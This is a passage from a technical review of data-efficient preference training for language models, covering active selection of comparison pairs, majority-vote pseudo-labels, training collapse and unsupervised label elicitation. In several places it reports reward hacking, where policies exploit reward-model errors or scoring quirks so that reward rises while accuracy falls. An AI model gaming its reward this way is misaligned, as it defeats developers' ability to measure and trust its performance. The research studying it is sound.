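Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because one example improved both models' scores on the operations puzzles even though neither model could complete any of them from partial text. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards and majority-vote rewards (covered in a later section) also worked mainly on well-matched tasks.

### From checked answers to preferences

Few prompts can also be enough when the feedback comes from another model. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Count*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on every token of a student's own responses. After training on 3,840 responses, the student scored 44.7 in mathematics when they all came from one prompt and 46.8 when each came from a different prompt. But the choice of prompt mattered a great deal. In programming, the student scored 53.3 before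 training and between 50.0 and 61.4 after training on a single prompt, so some prompts made it worse.

Preference training lacks some of the conditions that made these results possible. Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so one prompt with one pair provides only one training example.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model allows unlimited responses to one prompt, but the reward model itself needs comparisons from many prompts. The reward model also makes errors, which a policy would probably learn to exploit over two million attempts at one prompt. Checking each response against the reference answer, 12.7, leaves much less room for this.

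A comparison is also more ambiguous than a checked answer, as in the blue-sky example. More responses to the same prompt may not reveal what the labeller wanted.

### Preference training on small datasets

In *DEPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to complete tasks in fewer steps and with fewer tokens. Their method learns from single attempts marked desirable or undesirable, not from pairs. They tested it with 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of their data. The smallest share was 245 examples for BabyAI, where a model follows instructions in a simple grid world, and 783 for WebShop, a simulated online shop. They reported results by dataset size only for BabyAI.

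Averaged over two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, token use on BabyAI fell by a little over 10 per cent with 245 examples and by nearly 60 per cent with all 983. A quarter of the data therefore gave only about a fifth of the saving, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as keeping its efficiency gains at that size. The smaller dataset probably also meant fewer updates, since their standard recipe made three passes through the data. Even the smallest run started from models already trained on 972 demonstrations of BabyAI tasks.

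Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used DPO on even fewer prompts. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. Each pair set Shakespeare's own lines against the model's attempt. Training on 97 pairs, or on 65 pairs from sonnets the model had not seen, brought tiny gains. Expanding the 65 pairs to 325 by adding more rejected attempts at the same sonnets brought none. This fits the earlier evidence that extra pairs from old prompts add little, but GPT-2 can hardly write a sonnet, so there was little ability to bring out. A capable model might respond quite differently to 65 pairs. (A later section covers gains from about 1,000 selected pairs.)

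A few pairs can be enough to describe a preference, even if they are too few for training. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), a language model reads 10 to 50 pairs and writes a specification of what the judge seems to want. The specification then guides responses without any training. Averaged over seven datasets, these responses beat those of a DPO-trained model 64 per cent of the time with 10 pairs and 62 per cent with 50. The judge and the model that wrote the specifications were both Gemma models, which may have favoured this method.

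The exception was the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues, the broadest of the seven datasets. The specification lost to DPO on this data at five of the six sizes, and its win rate at 50 pairs was 30 per cent. No short description seems to capture what judges want across such varied conversations.

### Narrow behaviours and broad preferences

Formats and tones are the best candidates for training on few prompts. A capable model can already write in bullet points or in a friendly voice, and the same choice is right for most prompts, so $r$ is low. The prompts still need to show when the behaviour should not apply. If every training prompt comes from a child, the model may start using simple words with physicists too. The BabyAI result also suggests that even a behaviour as narrow as brevity can keep improving well beyond 245 examples.

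Broad preferences such as harmlessness depend much more on the situation. Refusing is right for some requests and wrong for others, and a model cannot learn the difference from a single prompt. Jinnai and Honda's results for harmlessness also suggest this.

A small prompt set can also damage abilities that it doesn't cover. In one experiment in *Beyond Prompt Count*, distillation on 48 instruction-following prompts raised the student's score on one instruction-following test from 30 to 43 per cent. But its score fell from 84 to 78 on another such test and from 81 to 68 on a programming test.

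## Choosing which prompts and comparisons to use

A reward model learns little from a comparison whose outcome it could already predict. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss weights each pair by the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. If the model gives one response a 99 per cent chance of winning and the judge picks that response, the weight is 0.01 and the model barely changes. With a 50 per cent prediction, the weight would be 0.5. Active selection means labelling the pairs from which the model is likely to learn most, instead of drawing pairs at random.

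### Measuring what a label is worth

Some pairs are ties, so an unpredictable outcome is not enough reason to choose a pair. The table gives invented predictions from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons but with different random starting values.

| Prompt and pair | Chance that the first response wins, from four reward models | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
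| The sky, for a six-year-old: simple words or equations | 94%, 95%, 95%, 96% | 95% | 0.7 points |
| The same prompt: two simple answers that differ by one word | 48%, 50%, 50%, 52% | 50% | 1.4 points |
| The sky, for an unknown reader: short and technical or long and simple | 10%, 20%, 80%, 90% | 50% | 35 points |

One selection signal is a small predicted margin, where the ensemble's average prediction is close to 50 per cent. This signal ranks the tie as highly as the pair for an unknown reader. Disagreement within the ensemble selects only the pair for an unknown reader, because some of the models seem to have learned "keep it short" and others "use simple words". A label on that pair would be evidence against one group or the other, while a label on the tie would give the models almost no information.

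The expected information from a label can be written as

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar p$ is the average of the $K$ predictions, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The pair for an unknown reader is worth about 0.4 bits, and the other two are worth about 0.001 bits each.

Preference variance rates a whole prompt instead of a pair. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, estimate it by sampling $n$ responses and using a reward model to predict the probability $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$:

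$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

Three responses with scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give a variance of about 0.001. Scores of 3, 0 and −3 give 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. A high variance therefore means that the reward model predicts clear winners, whereas selecting by the other two signals avoids pairs with a clear winner.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

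The largest reported saving from active selection comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that was instruction-tuned but not yet preference-trained. They had 200,000 distinct training prompts and allowed one comparison on each. The labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scored the two responses and drew the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels were noisy.

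They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the labeller | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random responses | Full retraining after each round |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 responses | After every 64 labels |
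| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The two of 16 with the most uncertain outcome | After every 64 labels |

Sixteen responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs. To choose among them, the exploration algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5 per cent. Each network predicts the winner of every pair, and the algorithm sends the labeller the pair on which the predictions vary most. For example, when a prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the predictions varied most for "positive" against "Neutral." and least for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

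After 64 labels, the reward model trains on them, and the policy then trains against the updated model. The policy trains on the labelled pairs, on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and on another 64 prompts that need no labels. Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by slightly changing the training signal for each response to $p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$. The constant $\epsilon$ makes training encourage responses slightly more than it discourages them.

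Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, even though the offline result came from the best of several saved checkpoints.

This tenfold saving combines the effects of using fresh responses and choosing which pairs to label. The online algorithm labels random pairs, so its lead over the offline one doesn't depend on active selection. Fresh responses should help because the reward model learns about the responses the policy currently writes, and Razin and colleagues found that accuracy matters on those responses. But the online algorithm also used the $\epsilon$ term and trained its policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline policy trained on random pairs. Some of the online algorithm's lead may therefore come from better use of the same labels.

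The step from online training to exploration tests active selection more cleanly, because the main difference is which pair gets labeled. Asghari and colleagues call the gains from both steps enormous, but the tenfold figure applies only to the two steps combined.

### The thousandfold projection

The same paper projects that a million labels with exploration would match a billion labels offline. Nobody has measured this thousandfold gain. It comes from fitting each algorithm's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with

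$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for that algorithm. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that would match $n$ labels with exploration:

$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{explore}}}\right)^{b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}}}.$$

If exploration has the larger $b$, the saving keeps growing with $n$. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, exploration's $b$ must be about 2.2 times the offline $b$. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data as in the experiment. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100 per cent, with no plateau or over-optimisation.

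The tenfold result was measured, but with labels from a model rather than people. The same model also judged the final win rates on 1,000 new prompts, so learning that model's quirks would have raised a policy's win rate. With human labellers, training would also have to pause for labels on each batch of 64, which is more than 300 pauses for 20,000 labels.

Other studies of active selection report smaller savings. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares many rules for choosing pairs. It reports results that match or beat those of earlier methods, using one-sixth of the data and one comparison per prompt.

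*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose prompts as well as pairs. Each reward model votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. Prompts with split votes go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO scored 44.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 after 18,300 labels. An earlier method that used an ensemble to choose pairs but not prompts got the same score with 27,300 labels, and online DPO with random pairs scored 40.5 per cent with 38,400.

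Those are single runs, but a control experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model supports the method. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeller at random, the win rate for a given number of labels was lower in all three runs, so the saving came from choosing the right prompts and not just from labelling fewer.

### Choosing prompts

Before anyone compares responses, researchers can also drop prompts that are unlikely to help. Guo and colleagues chose prompts by preference variance, which they measured on five responses per prompt. They trained models with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. A reward model chose the best and worst response to each prompt. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

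| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The benchmark has 805 questions, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance, but the order is the same in every row.

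In another test, Guo and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance and used the dataset's original labels. The uncorrected win rate was 37.0 per cent, compared with a peak of 36.5 when they trained on the full set. The half-point difference means little, but matching the full set with a tenth of the pairs would save a lot of training data. The paper doesn't compare this with a random tenth, so the result may partly reflect how little DPO gains from more data of the same kind. The labels also came from GPT-4, although the paper describes them as human. Selecting the prompts required five responses to every prompt and a reward model already trained on many comparisons.

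The theoretical argument is that prompts with low variance can't change the policy much. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the size of a prompt's DPO gradient that is proportional to $\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$:

1. Split the pairs into those with a preference probability within $c$ of one half and the rest.
2. The first group contributes at most an amount proportional to $c$.
3. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second group makes up at most $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of the pairs.
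4. The sum of the two contributions is smallest when $c$ is proportional to $\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$.

The bound uses the preferences implied by the policy. At the start of DPO these are all 50 per cent, so their variance is 0 even though the first update is not. The idea that low variance means a small update works better for the judge's preferences. If the judge has almost no preference between any of the responses, the labels push the policy in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Even then, although low variance guarantees a small update, the update from a high-variance prompt may not be useful.

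A prompt can also have clear winners and losers that the policy already ranks correctly. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much more probable the rejected response is than the chosen one under the current policy. The method groups similar prompts, generates responses for a few from each group, and then draws more prompts from groups where the policy makes large mistakes. It also returns to neglected groups, because sampling only the worst ones would produce many near-identical pairs. The method used a third of the computation to reach about the same accuracy as training on all the data. A reward model ranks the responses, so the method saves computing time but not human labels.

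The choice of prompts matters in reinforcement learning too. After five million additional prompts brought no improvement, Shen and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent on which the policy's responses scored lowest. They ranked prompts within each subject because typical scores differ between subjects such as mathematics and creative writing. High scores had often meant that the policy was exploiting the scoring, so the low-scoring prompts were safer to train on as well as more difficult.

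Adding the selected prompts to the original million raised the overall test score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. When training began with mathematics and programming, the score rose to 35.4. In a smaller model, the selected prompts made no difference for the first 2,000 training steps, but scores then kept rising while the baseline's levelled off. Keeping 20 or 50 per cent of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10 per cent.

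### Closest, most extreme or most uncertain

Researchers disagree about which pairs are best. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) favoured pairs whose responses have similar rewards. They sampled eight responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter policy and measured the gap between the two responses' DPO-implied rewards ($\beta h_\theta$ in the earlier notation) in each pair. Labelling the smallest-gap pair worked better than labelling a random one, and labelling the largest-gap pair worked worse. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to 15,000 others lowered the win rate.

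*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection method also took about 20 times as long per cycle as random choice. It first chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest implied reward gap. Yang and colleagues found that choosing pairs by this second rule did worse than choosing them at random. The result from Oh and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement, which they did not test.

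The experiments did show one benefit of active selection. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 points. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences between random and active selection were much smaller for the larger Llama model and the Qwen model.

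Theory gives some support for labelling close pairs. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to predict the preferred response in every pair. For each pair, they subtract the size of the estimated reward gap from the half-width of its confidence interval, then label the pair with the highest result. Many earlier methods instead label the pair with the widest interval, even if its winner is already clear. For example, they would choose a pair with an estimated gap of 2 ± 1.5 over one with a gap of 0.1 ± 0.4, although only the second pair's winner is unknown. Zhao and Jun's method scores these pairs −0.5 and 0.3, so it chooses the second.

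They calculated the saving for $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small true reward gap $\epsilon$ (not the training constant) and the rest have a gap of 1. Settling a gap of size $g$ takes roughly $1/g^2$ labels. The widest-interval rule spreads labels almost evenly across pairs, so it needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The new rule stops labelling a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

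The new rule gave higher held-out accuracy than five alternatives, including random choice, on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues. Zhao and Jun trained only the last layer of the reward model, which kept the experiment close to the theory. Labelling only the pairs with the smallest gaps failed badly in a simulation, because the close pairs all depended on the same feature and the other features got few labels.

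The value of collecting so many labels on close pairs depends on the goal. In the example, half of the 200 labels go to a pair on which judges split 52.5 to 47.5. Picking the wrong winner for that pair would barely affect a policy, since the two responses are almost equally good.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about close pairs. It scored 200 responses per prompt with a reward model and trained policies on 21 kinds of pair, defined by how far each response's score was from the prompt's average. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pairing a response two standard deviations above the average with one two below gave a win rate of 48.2 per cent. Pairing the highest and lowest scores gave 43.1 per cent, and pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the average gave 34.6 per cent. Training loss was lowest for the highest-lowest pairs, which suggests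 overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so bad that the policy learns little from telling it apart from a good one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* recommends using the worst of five responses as the rejected one, even when the chosen one comes from a much larger sample.

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers select pairs for different purposes. Asghari and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun choose pairs before they have labels, so choosing a pair with a predictable outcome wastes a label. *Finding the Sweet Spot* chooses pairs after the reward model has scored every response, to find those that will train the policy best. A wide gap between the two scores makes it more likely that the chosen response really is better.

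These studies also define "margin" differently. Yang and colleagues measure it with the policy, while *Finding the Sweet Spot* uses a separate reward model. A policy may score an excellent response and a terrible one about equally, so the same pair can have one of the smallest margins by the first measure and one of the largest by the second. Zhang and colleagues look for pairs on which the policy and the reward model disagree in this way.

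Which pairs are worth labelling also depends on the labeller. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs for which the ensemble's predictions were mostly between 29 and 71 per cent, reasoning that these were probably ties. The filter helped only slightly, but their labeller was a reward model, which always gives the same answer for the same pair. Human labellers often disagree about close pairs, so with them such a filter might help more, and a rule that seeks out close pairs might help less.

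## Preference pairs labelled by the model's own agreement

Active selection reduces the number of labels a developer has to buy. For questions with a definite final answer, a developer can also try to do without any labels. The model responds to each prompt many times, and the developer uses the most common answer as a pseudo-label in place of the known answer. The method assumes that correct solutions all end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to end in different ones.

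### From votes to pairs

Suppose a model writes eight responses to the sail problem. Five end in the correct answer, 12.7, two end in 16 and one ends in 4. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, work first released in November 2024, turn such votes into training data as follows:

1. Sample eight responses and count the votes for each final answer.
2. Discard the problem if the top answer has less than half the votes.
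3. Pick a response with the most common answer as the chosen one and a response with the least common answer as the rejected one.
4. Train on these pairs with a weighted form of DPO.
5. Repeat with the trained model, which becomes the new reference policy.

The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(x,y_c)-h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big) \;-\; \frac{w}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x), \qquad w=\frac{v_c-v_r}{k}.$$

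Here $v_c$ and $v_r$ are the votes for the chosen and rejected answers, $k$ is the number of responses, and $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens. The first term is the DPO loss, and the second trains the model to imitate the chosen response. In the example, $w$ is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. If nearly all the votes went to the chosen answer, $w$ would be close to 1. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy after one round was 61.0 per cent with these weights and 58.5 per cent when every pair had a weight of 1.

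The method can also use prompts written by the model. Prasad and colleagues showed a model four problems from the training set and had it write a similar one. The new problems don't need known answers, and the voting filter removes many that make no sense.

### Results against known answers

Prasad and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a base model from 2024, for two rounds. The table shows the share of test problems solved with one response per problem. MATH consists of competition problems.

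| Source of the preference pairs | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Scores from an existing reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| The model's own votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Known answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Known answers, plus votes on generated problems | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Labelling pairs by vote worked almost as well as labelling them with known answers, and the gaps of less than one point could be due to chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting scored slightly higher on MATH, at 23.2 per cent against 22.9. Known answers had a clearer lead on MATH, at 26.9 per cent against 24.6, when the Llama 3 model gave eight responses to each test problem and took the most common answer.

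The experiment was not entirely free of labels. Prasad and colleagues held out about 800 problems with known answers from each dataset and used them to choose checkpoints and the voting threshold. (A later section covers validation without labels.)

Voting also discarded most of the hard problems. In the first round, 5,300 of 6,700 training problems passed the filter on GSM8K, but the results list only 600 of 6,700 on MATH. The paper's text gives the share of MATH problems with a clear majority as around a quarter, which matches the results only if it includes the 1,200 generated problems that also passed. Training on known answers could use 2,700 of the original MATH problems, because it needs only one right and one wrong response to each.

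In the second round, the voting method had 1,200 original MATH problems and 2,500 generated ones, while the method that used known answers had 3,000 problems. The accuracy gap between them narrowed from 1.3 points to 0.6. Prasad and colleagues credit the generated problems, but they reported no run without them, so part of the improvement may come from a second round of training.

The table shows the measured trade-off between the number of pairs and their quality at different voting thresholds in the first round on MATH. The third column is the share of chosen responses that were correct minus the share of rejected responses that were correct.

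| Votes required | Training pairs | Lead of chosen over rejected responses | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

Up to a threshold of 50 per cent, better labels helped more than extra pairs. At 70 per cent the labels were better still, but the model barely improved on its untrained score of 14.5. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the 700 pairs at that threshold were too few and too similar.

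### Two ways a vote can be wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately analyses the two reasons a vote gives the wrong label. One is majority bias, where the model's most common answer is wrong. The other is sampling variation, where the most common answer among the sampled responses happens to differ from the one the model gives most often overall.

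Their analysis covers questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single response is correct, and let $m$ be the number of responses sampled, which is odd so that there are no ties. $B$ is 1 if $\rho$ is below one half, which means that the model's most common answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. $V_m$ is the probability that the sample misses the most common answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

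$$U_m = B + (1-2B)\,V_m.$$

If the most common answer is right, the label is wrong only when the sample misses it, so $U_m = V_m$. If the most common answer is wrong, the label is right only when the sample misses it, so $U_m = 1 - V_m$.

With 33 samples, the vote is wrong if 16 or fewer responses are correct. For a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, the probability is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{16}\binom{33}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,33-j}\approx 0.12.$$

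The same calculation gives 0.88 for a model that is right 40 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the vote is wrong for other sample sizes.

| Samples | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Extra samples make the label more reliable for the better model and less reliable for the worse one. A developer can't tell from the votes alone which of the two they have, because a split of 20 to 13 looks the same whether the 20 are right or wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that identifying majority bias generally requires outside information.

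Voting is harder to rely on for questions with two possible answers, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer. If a mathematics problem has many plausible wrong answers, a model that is right only 40 per cent of the time may still give the correct answer more often than any other. Majority bias arises when the model repeats the same mistake, for example because it misreads the problem in the same way each time.

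### What more prompts and more samples can fix

Wang and colleagues combine both errors in a bound on how well a policy trained with DPO on these labels fits the true preferences. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \;\le\; \tilde R + \alpha + e^{-2m\gamma^2} + G_N, \qquad G_N = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v\,\log(C/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{\log(C/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

$R$ is the policy's average loss on the true preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tilde R$ is its loss on the $N$ pseudo-labelled training pairs. $\alpha$ is the share of prompts on which the model's most common answer is wrong. The bound assumes that $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half on every prompt. In the last term, $v$ is the variance of the loss across pairs, and $C$ measures how many meaningfully different policies the training could produce.

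The proof has three steps:

1. A standard result limits how much worse the policy can do on new pseudo-labelled pairs than on the training pairs. The difference is at most $G_N$.
2. A wrong label changes the loss on a pair by at most 1, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. Replacing pseudo-labels with true preferences therefore adds at most the average of $U_m$ over prompts.
3. That average differs from $\alpha$ by at most the probability that a sample misses the most common answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, puts this probability at no more than $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$.

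| Term | More prompts | More samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $G_N$, from having few pairs | Shrinks | No change |
| $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$, from sampling variation | No change | Shrinks |
| $\alpha$, from majority bias | No change | No change |

The remaining term, $\tilde R$, depends on how well training fits the pseudo-labels. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the prompts and 40 per cent of the time on the rest. With 33 samples per prompt, about 27 per cent of the labels are wrong. Ten times as many prompts would leave that share unchanged, and unlimited samples per prompt would lower it only to 20 per cent.

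The bound is too loose for planning. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 33 samples, the sampling term is 0.52, while the exact probability is 0.12. Reducing that term to 0.05 takes 150 samples, although the exact probability reaches 0.05 with about 65. The proof also treats pairs as independent, but all the pairs from one prompt share a pseudo-label, so if it is wrong, they are all wrong.

Experiments in the same paper fit the analysis. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 83 competition problems without answers, and found that raising the number of samples from 16 to 64 made its labels and accuracy steadier. A general model of the same size solved only 0.8 per cent of the harder AIME 2025 problems before training, and nearly all its pseudo-labels on them were wrong. Training raised the agreement among its responses to almost 100 per cent, while its accuracy fell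 to zero.

Wang and colleagues also propose a training method that makes smaller updates on prompts with split votes. This can't help when the votes agree on a wrong answer. The method did at least as well as the best existing method in 24 of 30 tests, but that count includes two tests on AIME 2025 in which every method collapsed. The models in those two tests had solved less than 1 per cent of the problems before training.

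### How adding prompts can cause collapse

The bound describes a single update. If the model keeps generating new labels as it trains, errors can compound. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that matched the majority answer. At first it did as well as a model trained on known answers. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

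He and colleagues explain this as sharpening. Suppose the majority answer has probability $p$. Fully optimising the reward under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60 per cent rises to 80, 92 and then 97 per cent over three rounds. Real updates are smaller but also raise the percentage, whether or not the answer is correct.

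They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of using votes. In 22 cases the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. They picked six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and training on any one of them still corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. Similarly, in the one-problem experiments, training on the sail problem raised test scores even when its stored answer was wrong.

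Collapse also depends on the number of prompts. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 or fewer problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In Ding's model, each problem has its own parameter, and all the problems share one more, such as a general tendency towards certain answers. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameter gets $1/N$ of the training, while training on any problem updates the shared parameter. More problems therefore give the shared tendency more time to grow before the trained model settles on separate answers, and once that tendency dominates, the trained model gives the same answer to every problem.

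For two-answer questions with three samples each, the number of problems at which this happens is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^{*}/F(p)\big]}, \qquad F(p)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Here $p$ is the initial probability of the model's preferred answer to each problem, and $F(p)$ is the average push towards that answer, which peaks at $F^* \approx 0.096$ when $p = 0.79$. $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter, and $s$ is the size of the random disturbance that starts the drift. With invented values of $\lambda = 0.1$ and $s = 0.01$, the threshold is about 660 problems if $p = 0.6$ and about 3,400 if $p = 0.7$. Above $p = 0.79$, the mathematical model predicts no collapse of this kind for any number of problems.

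Ding tested the idea on a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The model also collapsed more when trained on larger sets. But the theory's numerical predictions for the network were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. One reason is that learning on one problem can help the model settle on separate answers to other problems, which protects against collapse, and this protection changes during training. The threshold between 128 and 512 is therefore unlikely to hold for other models.

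Prasad and colleagues used thousands of problems and saw no collapse. They ran two rounds, labelled their pairs only once per round, and chose checkpoints using problems with known answers. A third round added less than one point.

Training a model by rewarding its confidence removes the need to count final answers but seems to be less stable. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 57.7 on five benchmarks when trained this way, against 55.9 with majority votes. Rewarding only correct answer formatting raised the model's average from its initial 50.2 to 52.8, nearly half of the gain from voting. When Wang and colleagues ran both methods with a fixed training budget, confidence training collapsed in 11 of 30 tests and majority voting in three.

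### Labels that predict one another

Majority voting needs a final answer to count, so it can't decide which of two explanations of the blue sky is better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use agreement between the labels on different prompts instead. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score on

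$$U(D) = w\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D_{-i}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well a pretrained model predicts each label $y_i$ for input $x_i$, given all the other labelled examples, $D_{-i}$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling response A better than B and also B better than A, and $w$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Suppose the inputs are pairs of responses to children's questions. The model can predict each label from the others if the labels always favour simple words, but not if half favour simple words and half favour equations for no apparent reason. The contradiction count rules out trivial solutions, such as labelling every statement true.

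Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Draw another example, or return to an old one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a small probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

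Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and tested them against reference labels. Each training set for the three main tasks had about 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

| Task | Trained on reference or human labels | Trained on GPT-4o labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
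| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

In the third row, which is closest to preference training, ICM beat human labels. But only one person labelled each training pair, while the test labels were the majority view of four people. ICM therefore did better than noisy individual judgements, but the result doesn't show that it would beat carefully checked ones.

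In a larger test, Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs with ICM, trained a reward model on them and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Claude reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Its scores were higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. Anthropic had earlier described a similar experiment with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model judged the assistants in both experiments, so human users might rank them differently.

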